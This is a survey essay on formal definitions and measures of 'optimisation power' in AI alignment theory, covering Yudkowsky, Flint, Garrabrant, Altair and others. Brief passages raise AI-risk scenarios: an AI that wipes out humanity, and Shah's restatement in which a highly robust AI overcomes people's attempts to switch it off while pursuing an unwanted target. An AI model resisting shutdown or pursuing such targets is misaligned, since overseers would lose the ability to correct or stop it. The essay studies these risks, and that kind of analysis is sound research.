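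Optimisation power is also hard to measure. Yudkowsky admits that the narrowness of the target a search hits "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables", and suggests reasoning about growth in AI with quantities that are easier to observe. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects more strongly that the definition cannot help to track the pace of AI development, because it only restates how one would infer anything by Bayes' rule. That is largely true of the definition on its own, since getting a number from it also requires a ranking and a baseline, and neither comes with an ordinary test score.

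### Cost, wealth and buttons

If the resources a search uses do not count, trying every option is usually the best method, as Tim Tyler pointed out in the comments on *Optimization*. A program that checks all 1,048,576 settings of a machine will find the best one and score 20 bits, the maximum, however long it takes. The same objection came up when the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether anyone had a fully worked-out definition. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong (2012) replied that the measure already includes time indirectly, because an AI that someone will destroy in a year scores zero if its search would take longer than that to produce anything.

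If the program checks 10,000 settings a second, it will typically reach about 13 bits after one second and 20 bits in less than two minutes. An algorithm therefore has a score only as part of a particular system, with its hardware, power supply and deadline. Armstrong accepted this, and his critic largely withdrew the objection.

Wealth also lets people bring about improbable outcomes, and Hanson asked what distinguishes wealth from intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimisation in any single domain, and relied on his fuller definition to make the distinction. Another commenter imagined a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and gains far more optimisation power than Einstein. Conversely, a brilliant AI that cannot affect anything outside its computer scores zero on this measure.

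This may be acceptable for judging danger, since the harm comes from what a system actually does. *Optimization* argues that an AI which wipes out humanity is just as deadly if people insist it is "not really intelligent". However, anyone deciding whether to connect an isolated AI to the internet needs to know what it could do once connected, and its current score of zero does not measure that.

Pressing a button can also score enormously. Suppose one of two buttons creates the best possible world for whoever presses it and the other delivers a sandwich. Pressing the first is no harder than pressing the second, but it scores far higher when compared with everything that might have happened to the world. One reply is to compare the press only with a random choice between the two buttons. It then scores one bit, and the rest of the credit goes to whoever built the device. Yudkowsky took a similar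 view when a commenter on *Optimization* noted how much a car builder owes to the surrounding society. He speaks of "optimization processes" partly because building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science.

The score can also be far too low. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and surrounds the sun with machinery to make sure the coin is gone. A system with a low score may therefore still have changed the world a great deal.

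### Rare solutions and difficult problems

Shortly before Yudkowsky wrote, researchers produced a program that plays draughts perfectly from the standard starting position. Yudkowsky thinks playing draughts still requires optimisation, even though the program follows a fixed procedure that fully determines its moves. He considers the program the most powerful possible optimiser for the game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

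Some easy tasks also score highly, which is harder to explain. A commenter named Toby compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, yet this task is much harder than the first, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. The first task would be harder for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed. He would treat "impressiveness" as a separate, more complicated idea built on optimisation power.

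A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* makes the same point with subtraction. Finding the number that gives 10 when added to 3 is trivial, but no known method can quickly find satisfying values for all long logical formulas. If a random guess is equally likely to solve a particular subtraction problem and a particular formula, a pocket calculator that solves the first and a revolutionary algorithm that solves the second would score the same number of bits. The measure shows how rare a good solution is, which may be a poor guide to how capable a system must be to find it.

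The measure also does not show how much better the solution is. Armstrong argued that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. A commenter answered that this is a fact about the problem, since no optimiser can add much if half of all solutions already achieve 99% of what is possible. That defends the formula, but anyone assessing a risk still has to find out separately how much good or harm the extra bits do.

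Uncertain results cause a related difficulty. In the eight-outcome puzzle, one plan might guarantee the second-best outcome while another gives an even chance of the best or the fourth best. Either plan could be preferable, depending on how much better the best outcome is, which a ranking does not show. Yudkowsky therefore uses a utility function for such cases and compares a plan's expected utility with that of all other possible plans. His original measure also fails some axioms that later researchers proposed for any measure of optimisation.

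### Repeated runs and tail probabilities

Bits from independent successes add up, so a program's score rises when it runs repeatedly, even if it becomes no more capable. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. Solving it once scores 3 bits, and solving it twice scores 6, because only one of the 64 combined outcomes is best. The commenter proposed separating the total optimisation a system has applied so far from its power, which would be the expected number of bits per run. A robot that reaches the best state (3 bits) half the time and the second best (2 bits) otherwise would have a power of 2.5 bits, however often it runs.

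Whether the bits from two runs add up also depends on the goal. Two second-best results score 4 bits if only combinations at least as good in both runs count. If the goal is only to minimise the sum of the two ranks, a best result and a third-best one are just as good, so six of the 64 combinations qualify instead of four, and the score is 3.4 bits.

Using the score as evidence of an optimiser also raises a statistical problem. The score is based on a tail probability, the chance of doing at least this well without an optimiser, but Bayes' rule compares the probability of the actual outcome with and without one. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser was there. The same can happen in the eight-outcome puzzle. If an optimiser would reach the best outcome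 95% of the time and the second best 5% of the time, the second-best outcome scores 2 bits but is two and a half times as likely without an optimiser (12.5%) as with one (5%).

The commenter accepted that the inference works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Otherwise the bits are not enough, and the observer also needs a second distribution describing what an optimiser would probably do. Yudkowsky's requirement to infer a system's goal and power, and then predict from them, is one way to get that distribution.

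### The baseline problem

Most of these difficulties depend on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the optimiser. Armstrong asked, "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?" Suppose a driver reaches the airport by taking the one correct exit at each of ten three-exit junctions. If the baseline is choosing exits at random, which would succeed once in 59,049 trips, the driver scores 15.8 bits. If the baseline is an ordinary taxi driver who gets there 95% of the time, the score is 0.07 bits. If it is a random arrangement of the atoms in the car, the score is enormous.

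People often choose a baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that a solution won't seem improbable to a person who finds it obvious, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thinks this is one reason people said AI had made no progress, since they were comparing machines with what any human could do.

Even if all outcomes are treated as equally likely, someone still has to choose which outcomes to list. Suppose a program has to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can. It prints 0, which scores 33 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66 bits if it allows twenty, although the task is no harder. Tyler also raised this objection, and noted that many real searches have no natural limit on the number of options.

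A more principled baseline would be whatever an observer expects to happen, but an observer who knows about the optimiser expects it to succeed. Demski discussed this problem in 2023, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives him to the airport. Yudkowsky does not know which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he fully expects to arrive. To get a baseline of random turns, he has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport but remember everything he knows about the city. Demski called this construction "rather artificial". It is often clear how to do it in a particular case, but a general procedure would have to identify the agent before forgetting it. Demski therefore regarded the measure as a check on agents one has already found, not a way of finding them.

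Armstrong had run into a similar problem in 2012. A complete description of the world includes whether the AI is in it, so no world with the AI is identical to one without it. To compare them, someone has to decide which differences to ignore, which is hard if the AI has changed a great deal.

The problem is worst for an observer who knows everything. If such an observer's baseline includes the optimiser, the outcome was certain and the score is zero. Someone with ordinary uncertainty can avoid this by leaving the optimiser out of the baseline. For example, a person who gives a room one chance in 2,048 of becoming tidy without a cleaning robot can credit the robot with 11 bits. But in a world without chance, an all-knowing observer knows whether the room would have become tidy anyway. If so, the robot scores zero, and if not, it scores infinitely many bits. The scores in between come from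 the observer's ignorance. Yudkowsky accepts something similar about the decision to treat a system as an optimiser at all, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as a mechanism without referring to its goals.

Some kinds of optimiser have a more natural baseline. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes systems that select from an explicit set of options from systems that steer events as they happen. A program that tests a million chip designs is a selection process, and one can compare its choice with a design picked at random. A driver is a controller and takes only one path, so the alternatives exist only in an observer's model. Training looks more like selection. A search that keeps the best ten of a million models applies 16.6 bits, and one can check how models picked at random would have scored. Applying the measure to the choice of a whole model, as some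 later work does, is therefore more promising than applying it to the model's behaviour in the world.

For controllers, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests a fixed reference agent that always takes a "null action" and lets the environment run its course. This suits the cleaning robot, but a driver who does nothing never arrives, so every successful driver would get an infinite score. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests using a universal prior on a simple reference machine instead. This would deal with Toby's example, because a short program prints the alternating string, which would therefore score few bits. But the score would then depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does.

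The baseline matters less when two systems have the same goal. The system that achieves the better outcome always scores at least as many bits, because the outcomes that match or beat a better result are a subset of those that match or beat a worse one. Changing the baseline therefore cannot reverse their order, whereas changing the reference machine can reverse the order of two agents under Legg and Hutter's formula. But the preference ranking already shows which outcome is better. Bits are needed to measure how much more one system has done than another, or to compare systems with different goals, such as a machine that counts sand and one that calculates pi, and both results change with the baseline.

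## The attempt to derive a measure of optimisation from axioms

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so it doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) looked for a measure based on utility functions, which do capture these differences. They took Claude Shannon's information theory as their example. "Information" was a vague word until Shannon found ways to measure it in bits, on one scale for every kind of message, and they hoped to make "optimisation" equally precise.

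They began by adapting Yudkowsky's formula to measure the share of the baseline's expected utility, rather than of its probability, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. They measured every utility from the worst outcome, so the score doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of zero and scale. Suppose the three results in the maze, with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, are equally likely under the baseline. The quick exit supplies 10 of the 16 units of utility, so it scores 0.68 bits.

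Suppose we add a disaster with utility −1,000 and probability zero to the outcomes. Measured from the disaster's utility, the three real outcomes are worth 1,010, 1,006 and 1,000. The quick exit now accounts for about a third of the total and scores 1.58 bits, so an impossible event has more than doubled its score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula because of this sensitivity to impossible events. By their own formula, such an event moves the score towards Yudkowsky's, which is also 1.58 bits here, although they thought it could make the score arbitrarily low.

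### Wentworth's equivalence between utility and description length

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) seemed to offer a more direct way to get from utilities to bits. It showed that any agent that maximises expected utility is also trying to shorten the description of the world under some code. For example, if a code gives short descriptions to worlds containing a finished house and long ones to worlds containing piles of timber, a builder who turns the timber into a house shortens the description of the world.

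The first step is to turn the utility function u into a probability distribution m that gives more probability to better outcomes:

m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x)

An efficient code for m uses −log₂ m(x) bits to describe outcome x, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). If an action leads to outcomes with probabilities q, the average length of the description is called the cross-entropy of q and m:

−Σ q(x) log₂ m(x) = log₂ Z − E_q(u)

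Here E_q(u) is the expected utility of the action. Since log₂ Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also gives the shortest average description. In the maze, Z is 1,089, and the descriptions of the quick exit, the slow exit and no exit take 0.09, 4.09 and 10.09 bits. An even gamble between the quick exit and no exit averages 5.09 bits, which is longer than the slow exit's 4.09. An agent that minimises average description length therefore takes the slow exit, as it did when it maximised utility.

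Cross-entropy equals the entropy of q plus the KL divergence of q from m. Wentworth concluded from this that when the entropy of q is fixed, maximising utility means making the world resemble m as closely as possible. MacDermott later noted in the comments that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already turned preferences into a probability distribution in the same way.

The equivalence does not provide a natural unit, however. Taking the quick exit instead of the slow one saves four bits, which is the difference between their utilities of 10 and 6. Doubling the utilities to 20, 12 and 0 represents the same preferences but increases the saving to eight bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these bits are just units of utility.

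Wentworth had noticed that the scale of the utilities could be chosen freely, but still argued in the comments that compression gives a meaningful way to call a change large or small. In the example discussed, a person likes three quarters of 2¹⁰⁰ possible states equally and dislikes the rest. Specifying a state takes 100 bits in general and 99.58 bits if it must be one the person likes, so the goal seems to require very little optimisation. But this difference of 0.42 bits comes from counting states, as Yudkowsky's measure does when all states are equally likely. With Wentworth's code, the number of bits saved by moving from a disliked state to a liked one depends on the scale. It is one bit if their utilities are 0 and 1, and ten bits if they are 0 and 10.

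One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that the scale of the utilities might have a meaning after all, because real systems probably do not always choose the best option. They may only choose better options more often, and the scale could represent how strongly they favour them. That would require a way to infer the scale from the system's behaviour, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

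### Six requirements

In a second post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties they wanted and worked out which measures have them. The measure OP(p, q, u) depends on the baseline distribution p, the distribution q that an action produces, and the utility function u. They assumed a finite number of outcomes and set six formal requirements:

1. **Continuity.** Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
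2. **Invariance under scaling.** OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every positive number α.
3. **Invariance under translation.** OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every number β.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q(u) = E_p(u).
5. **Strict monotonicity.** OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever E_q(u) > E_r(u), where r is the distribution that another action produces.
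6. **Convex-linearity.** OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) for every λ between 0 and 1.

The two invariance requirements are needed because the zero and scale of utility are arbitrary. The fourth and fifth requirements together make the score positive when expected utility rises above the baseline and negative when it falls below. Convex-linearity means that an action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. This requirement comes from an analogy with Shannon entropy, which is the average information in single events.

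They added a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". They meant "not weird" to rule out cases like the impossible disaster. "Interesting" meant that the measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* objected to the fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose a person who wants money could earn more from a menial job than from robbing someone and getting away with it. The robbery then scores lower, although it may be much harder to do. The reply was that a measure of difficulty would be reasonable, but that the requirements count only useful optimisation.

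### What Proposition 1 proves

Proposition 1 states that a measure meets all six formal requirements if and only if it is the expected value, under q, of some version of the agent's own utility function. The version must have an average of zero under the baseline and must depend continuously on p and u. Every such measure therefore has the form:

OP(p, q, u) = [E_q(u) − E_p(u)] / s(p, u)

Here s is a positive scale that does not depend on the action. It doubles when all the utilities double and stays the same when a constant is added to them. One possible choice is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes.

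The proof starts from convex-linearity. Any distribution q is a mixture of outcomes that are each certain, so its score must be the average of their scores. For a given baseline and set of preferences, these scores form a utility function, v. The invariance requirements ensure that v does not depend on which version of u represents the preferences. Strict monotonicity ensures that v ranks every gamble in the same order as u, so by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern the two can differ only in their zero and scale. The baseline must score zero, which fixes the zero of v and leaves only the scale free. Conversely, any measure of this form meets each requirement.

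The six formal requirements are therefore compatible, apart from a technical exception for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The "impossibility" in the post's title comes from the seventh requirement, because a measure that only reports expected utility provides no new information. That requirement is informal, so this last step is a judgement, not a theorem. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result "moderately strong evidence" and allow that a subtler choice of s might produce something interesting.

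The choice of s does not affect which of two actions serves a goal better, but it can affect which of two systems with different goals has optimised more. Suppose a machine that counts sand raises its chance of a correct count from 50% to 75%, while a machine that calculates pi raises its chance of a correct result from 1% to 21%. If s is the difference between the best and worst outcomes, the sand-counter scores 0.25 and the pi-calculator 0.20. Some commenters preferred to divide by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline instead. The sand-counter then scores 0.5 and the pi-calculator about 2, so the order reverses.

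Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that any measure could make this comparison properly. The commenter described two agents that are identical except for their goals, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one, and asked whether they should score the same because they are equally able, or whether the one that succeeds should score higher. The reply was that the agent with the easy task would probably score higher. If so, a higher score does not necessarily indicate a more capable system.

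### Garrabrant's alternative

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered which requirement to drop, and presented a proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that drops convex-linearity. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever the goal. The amount of optimisation is the least disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score for an improvement is:

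OP(p, q, u) = min D(p‖r), over all distributions r with E_r(u) ≥ E_q(u)

An action gets no extra credit for changing things the agent does not care about. If the action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance to q that would bring expected utility back up to the baseline's.

Suppose there are two outcomes, each with probability 1/2 under the baseline, and an action raises the probability of the better one to 3/4. With only two outcomes, the nearest distribution that does at least as well is the one the action produced, so the score is:

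½ log₂(½ / ¾) + ½ log₂(½ / ¼) ≈ 0.21 bits

Yudkowsky's measure gives the better outcome 1 bit and the worse one 0 bits, so the action scores 0.75 bits on average. Doing nothing still scores 0.5 bits, because the better outcome happens half the time anyway, whereas it scores zero on Garrabrant's measure.

The same example shows why convex-linearity fails. If the agent tosses a coin to decide between the action and doing nothing, the better outcome has a probability of 5/8. Convex-linearity would require a score of half of 0.21 bits, or about 0.10, but Garrabrant's measure gives about 0.05. The score therefore depends on the whole distribution and is not an average of scores for single outcomes, whereas Shannon's entropy is an average of the information in each event.

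Another drawback is that making the better outcome certain scores infinitely many bits, because it rules out an outcome that is possible under the baseline. Reversing the order of the distributions in the KL divergence would avoid this. Making the better outcome certain would then score 1 bit, as on Yudkowsky's measure, and giving it a probability of 3/4 would score 0.19 bits.

The other drawback of Garrabrant's measure is that strict monotonicity can fail when expected utility falls. It holds when expected utility rises, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that the measure meets the other five formal requirements. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and are equally likely under the baseline, so expected utility starts at 1. One action gives the worst outcome a probability of 10% and the middle one 90%, which lowers expected utility to 0.9 and scores −0.10 bits. Another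 gives the worst outcome 56% and the best 44%, which lowers expected utility further, to 0.88, but scores only −0.01 bits.

The table applies each proposal to the case with two outcomes, using utilities of 1 and 0 where they matter. The Altair row refers to an earlier proposal, adapted by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, that divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility.

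| Measure | Better outcome raised from 1/2 to 3/4 | Doing nothing | Formal requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.75 bits | 0.5 bits | Continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, strict monotonicity |
| Utility-weighted version of Yudkowsky | 0 bits | 0 bits | The same three |
| Wentworth (bits saved) | 0.25 bits | 0 bits | Invariance under scaling |
| Garrabrant | 0.21 bits | 0 bits | Convex-linearity, and strict monotonicity for some losses |
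| Altair, adapted | 0.5 | 0 | Invariance under translation |
| Gain divided by best minus worst | 0.25 | 0 | None |

The utility-weighted version is zero for every action when there are only two outcomes, because all the utility above the worst outcome comes from the better one.

### Does optimisation need utilities at all?

Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, had two aims for a measure based on expected utility, or EU. It should be positive when EU is rising and negative when EU is falling. Constant positive power should also make EU grow exponentially, because optimisers tend to improve themselves and so get better at improving. The plain rate of change fails the second aim, since a constant rate gives growth in a straight line. Dividing the rate by EU gives exponential growth, but a system whose EU is negative and falling then gets a positive score. Altair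 tentatively settled on:

OP = (dEU/dt) / |EU|

This score is infinite or undefined when EU is zero, and it depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If EU is 10 and rising by 1 a day, the score is 10% a day. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers the score to 0.9% a day. Altair suggested that there might be a natural zero, since a system with no resources cannot do anything. A commenter answered that this confuses how good the world is now with the means to improve it later, and saw no reason why constant power should produce exponential growth.

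By 2023 Altair had stopped using utilities to define optimisation. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argued that a system optimises when its state moves up an ordering, and that only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles. An ordering alone cannot settle such choices, as with the two plans for the eight-outcome puzzle. Gradient descent never faces such a choice because it only follows the slope downwards, and natural selection does not choose between gambles either. Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* therefore keeps Yudkowsky's approach of using an ordering of states and a baseline probability for each.

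One participant in the discussion acknowledged that, if Altair is right, it matters much less that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the size of improvements. To stop the measure from giving inaction a positive score, the same participant suggested subtracting the average score that the new distribution would get if it were its own baseline. In the example with two outcomes, the action then scores 0.44 bits instead of 0.75, and doing nothing scores zero.

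Others thought that even processes without goals might need weights. One commenter suggested that if a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, those frequencies might serve as something like utilities. The commenter saw that it would be circular to infer utilities from a system's behaviour and then use them to measure how well it optimises. Altair replied that the theory covered only deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so frequencies did not apply.

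Orderings cause difficulties even in deterministic systems. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers two agents whose environments move through many states. An ordering can compare their final states, but someone has to choose when the process ends. It cannot give an average over time, because ranks don't show how much better one state is than another. That leaves comparing the agents' best, worst or median states, and these comparisons may favour different agents. Altair responded that one should never combine states along a path, because the value of a later state makes that of earlier ones irrelevant.

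Turning the ordering into bits and adding them up would solve this problem, but an agent that maximised the total would be treating bits as a reward, which can conflict with its own utilities. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain gives an expected utility of 3 but only 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the best and the worst gives an expected utility of only 2 but an average of 0.79 bits, so an agent that maximised bits would take the gamble despite preferring the certain outcome.

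*Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page that defends Altair's kind of definition, accepts part of this criticism. An ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving upwards, but comparing how strongly two systems optimise typically also requires a probability measure or a utility function. Altair's position therefore works better as a definition of optimisation than as a measure of it, and answering questions about capability and alignment usually requires a measure.

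### The authors' doubts, and steps in sequence

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended their project with doubts about its premise. Shannon had to find a measure of information because probability does not measure it directly, but utility may already measure optimisation directly. They also took seriously Altair's view that utilities are the wrong starting point. Their broadest concern was that the analogy with information theory might hold only in form, and that a search for the right measure may need to start from a clear use for it.

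They thought the most promising next step was to study several acts of optimisation in a row. Shannon required the information in independent events to add up, and a similar rule for optimisation would be:

OP(p₁, p₃, u) = OP(p₁, p₂, u) + OP(p₂, p₃, u)

Garrabrant's measure breaks this rule. Raising the better outcome's probability from 1/2 to 3/4 in one step scores 0.21 bits, but going from 1/2 to 5/8 and then to 3/4 scores 0.05 bits per step, or 0.10 in total. An agent could therefore double its score by combining its work into one step. The rule also narrows the measures that Proposition 1 allows, because the steps add up only if the scale s stays the same when the baseline changes. So s can be the difference between the best and worst outcomes, but not the standard deviation.

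Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* defines a measure that satisfies the rule by construction. Each state gets a score in bits against a fixed baseline, and the optimisation between two states is the difference between their scores. A system that moves from the top quarter of states (2 bits) to the top 1/32 (5 bits) has gained 3 bits, however many steps it took. Altair reserves "optimisation power" for the bits gained per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Altair also subtracts the average gain from a range of starting states, to allow for systems whose scores would rise anyway, and proposes studying the whole curve of scores over time, since the score of an agent that invests in resources may fall before it rises.

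*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) derives a logarithmic measure of value from axioms about an agent that divides a limited resource among several goals. It also considers gains that compound, for which a logarithm makes successive steps add up. If a quantity grows from 10 to 20 and then to 40, each step counts as one doubling. Altair's 2012 formula is the rate of change of the logarithm of expected utility, so it has the same property while expected utility stays positive. But counting doublings makes sense only if the quantity has a real zero, as money and energy do and utility does not. The paper also acknowledges that its axiom of scale invariance already reflects compounding, and that a parallel additive axiom would have led to a linear measure.

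*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) takes optimisation power as an input instead of deriving it. An optimiser of power k turns a starting distribution over states into a new one. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k grows without limit, probability concentrates on states where the target is high, and the expected target approaches its maximum. These conditions still hold if every k is doubled, so they describe the effect of more power without fixing a unit.

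## Flint's definition of an optimising system

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposed a definition that treats the optimiser and whatever it acts on as one physical system and depends only on how that system changes over time. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure and most of its successors, it does not need a baseline for what would have happened without the optimiser.

### The target set and the basin of attraction

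Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set (the *basin of attraction*) towards a small set of states (the *target set*), and continues to do so when something disturbs it.

A ball in a valley is a simple example. The basin contains every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom. The ball still ends up at the bottom if someone pushes it while it is rolling, but not if someone puts it outside the valley or reshapes it into a cube. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

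Flint mentions a heat regulator only in passing, but the definition fits a thermostat well. Suppose it is 5°C outside, and a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls below 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C. A cold room warms up and a hot one loses heat to the outside, so both end up in the target range. Opening a window for a few minutes makes no lasting difference. But Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will chill the room, because each fall in temperature triggers more cooling.

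Flint imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. The basin contains every arrangement in which the builders are healthy and the materials are usable, and the target set contains those in which the house matches the blueprint. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day.

Flint compares optimising systems in three respects:

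- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how clearly one can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust.

The builders are far more robust than the ball. A small change to the blueprint would give them a new target, whereas changing the ball's target would mean reshaping the valley. A tree is robust because it grows towards its full size even after someone cuts it off at the base, but it has little duality because no part of it optimises the rest.

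A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, because it can lift the ball over a barrier. It also adds weaknesses, because one changed bit in its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Easy retargeting therefore lets people give a machine a useful goal, but it also lets a small error give it a bad one.

### Filan's bottle cap

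In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan had argued against definitions under which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap would count as an optimiser under these definitions, because far more water stays in the bottle with the cap on. But the cap is just a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in.

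Yudkowsky could exclude the cap because describing its shape is simpler than attributing a goal to it. Filan was uneasy with this answer because he thought a program that optimises imperfectly, in ways that are easy to predict from its code, should still count as an optimiser. He therefore added a harder case, his own liver. It is complex, and almost any change to how it works would lower his bank balance, yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

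On Flint's definition, a capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because nothing in it moves towards a target. The cap keeps the water in the states where it started, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and nothing brings back a molecule that escapes. The lack of search does not disqualify the bottle, since the ball does no searching either and is an optimising system.

A person trying to earn money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system. Flint rejects the question of whether the person's liver is the optimiser, because the liver is a necessary part of the system but the system as a whole does the optimising.

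The test that Filan criticised can also miss optimisers, as described in Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. For example, suppose one robot moves a ball to its target while a second stands ready to do so if the first is missing. Removing the first robot would not change where the ball ends up, even though that robot moved it. Flint's definition avoids this problem because it applies to the robots and the ball together.

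Filan wanted a definition that people could check by reading a program's code, because one purpose of identifying optimisers is to avoid running dangerous ones. Applying Flint's definition requires knowing how the system behaves, including under disturbances. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser, which requires an internal search, is closer to Filan's aim. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the definition he wanted.

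A commenter on Filan's post defended the behavioural approach by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms. This cap and an ordinary one would both keep the water in under ordinary conditions, but only the superintelligent cap would still do so if people were determined to remove it. On this view, an optimiser differs from an ordinary cap by succeeding in a wider range of circumstances, which is close to what Flint calls robustness.

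### What the definition gains and loses

Flint's definition treats agent and environment as one system, so it covers trees and economies, where it is hard to say which part is the agent. It also allows for damage to the agent. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot represent such damage, because in their model the environment can affect an agent only through observations and rewards.

The definition does not give a single number. One could try to calculate a number by comparing the sizes of the two sets. If a ball can start anywhere in a valley 1,024 metres wide and always stops within the same one-metre stretch, the system has narrowed its position by ten bits. But adding the robot leaves the figure at ten bits, although the system can now overcome many more obstacles. The figure also depends on how one counts states, much as Yudkowsky's score depends on the baseline. A commenter on Flint's essay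 complained that it gives no criterion for how large the sets should be relative to each other.

Another commenter argued that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside the basin after a disturbance will by definition still move towards the target. Without that condition, the definition describes an attractor, a standard idea in the mathematics of changing systems, and Flint acknowledges the close connection. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, notes that most definitions of optimisation count attractors, while people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, which the ball in the valley is not.

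In the comments on the essay, Wentworth objected that the definition requires a process that happens over time. A program might find the minimum of a function by solving an equation once, without improving a guess step by step. Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice, since even solving a quadratic equation involves computing a square root, which is usually done by repeated improvement. Wentworth answered that these repeated steps optimise a subproblem, not the original problem. If an AI works this way, aligning the parts that solve subproblems may not align the whole.

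A third participant suggested that the one-step program would qualify as an optimising system if the system included the memory that will hold the program's answer, since that memory can start in any state and always ends up holding the solution. Wentworth pointed out that the same is true of any deterministic program that produces an output, and the participant accepted that nearly every program would then qualify.

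### Shah's restatement of the alignment problem

In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the definition to restate several arguments about AI risk. In Shah's version, an AI solves a task if adding the AI to the task's environment creates an optimising system for that task. An AI is more general if it can solve more tasks and a wider variety of them. More capable AI systems can overcome more disturbances, which may include people's attempts to switch them off. The danger is a highly robust system whose target set is not the one people wanted.

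This argument does not mention internal search or a mesa-objective. Shah thought these categories were less natural in Flint's framework and counted that as an advantage, because a system can be dangerously robust however it works inside. Shah also could not find a way to express outer alignment in the framework, which describes only what a system does and so cannot represent an objective that programmers wrote down but the system may not pursue. Shah concluded that outer alignment might matter less as a concept. The framework may instead be leaving out something developers need, since they have to choose a training objective before there is any behaviour to observe.

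Shah did see it as a drawback that the framework has no notion of what a system is trying to do, so it cannot easily express whether an AI is trying to help its user. Flint suggested starting with a person pursuing a goal, which is already an optimising system. An aligned AI would then be one that makes this system faster or more robust without changing its target set.

Flint's definition can distinguish the maze agent that seeks doors from the one that seeks red things once someone repaints a door and the two agents go to different places. This only works for disturbances that someone tries or can predict. If the agents behave differently only in a situation that nobody has tested, finding the difference in advance requires some knowledge of what happens inside them.

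### The agent structure problem

We might learn something about a system's mechanism from its behaviour, if only certain kinds of mechanism can optimise reliably. The wiki page *Agent structure problem* traces this idea within the field to a short 2019 post by Garrabrant. *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* (Wentworth, 2022) gives a later version, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) sets out what a theorem would need. If the idea is right, good performance in enough environments would be evidence of an internal planner. Otherwise, searching a model for planners could miss dangerous systems that work in some other way.

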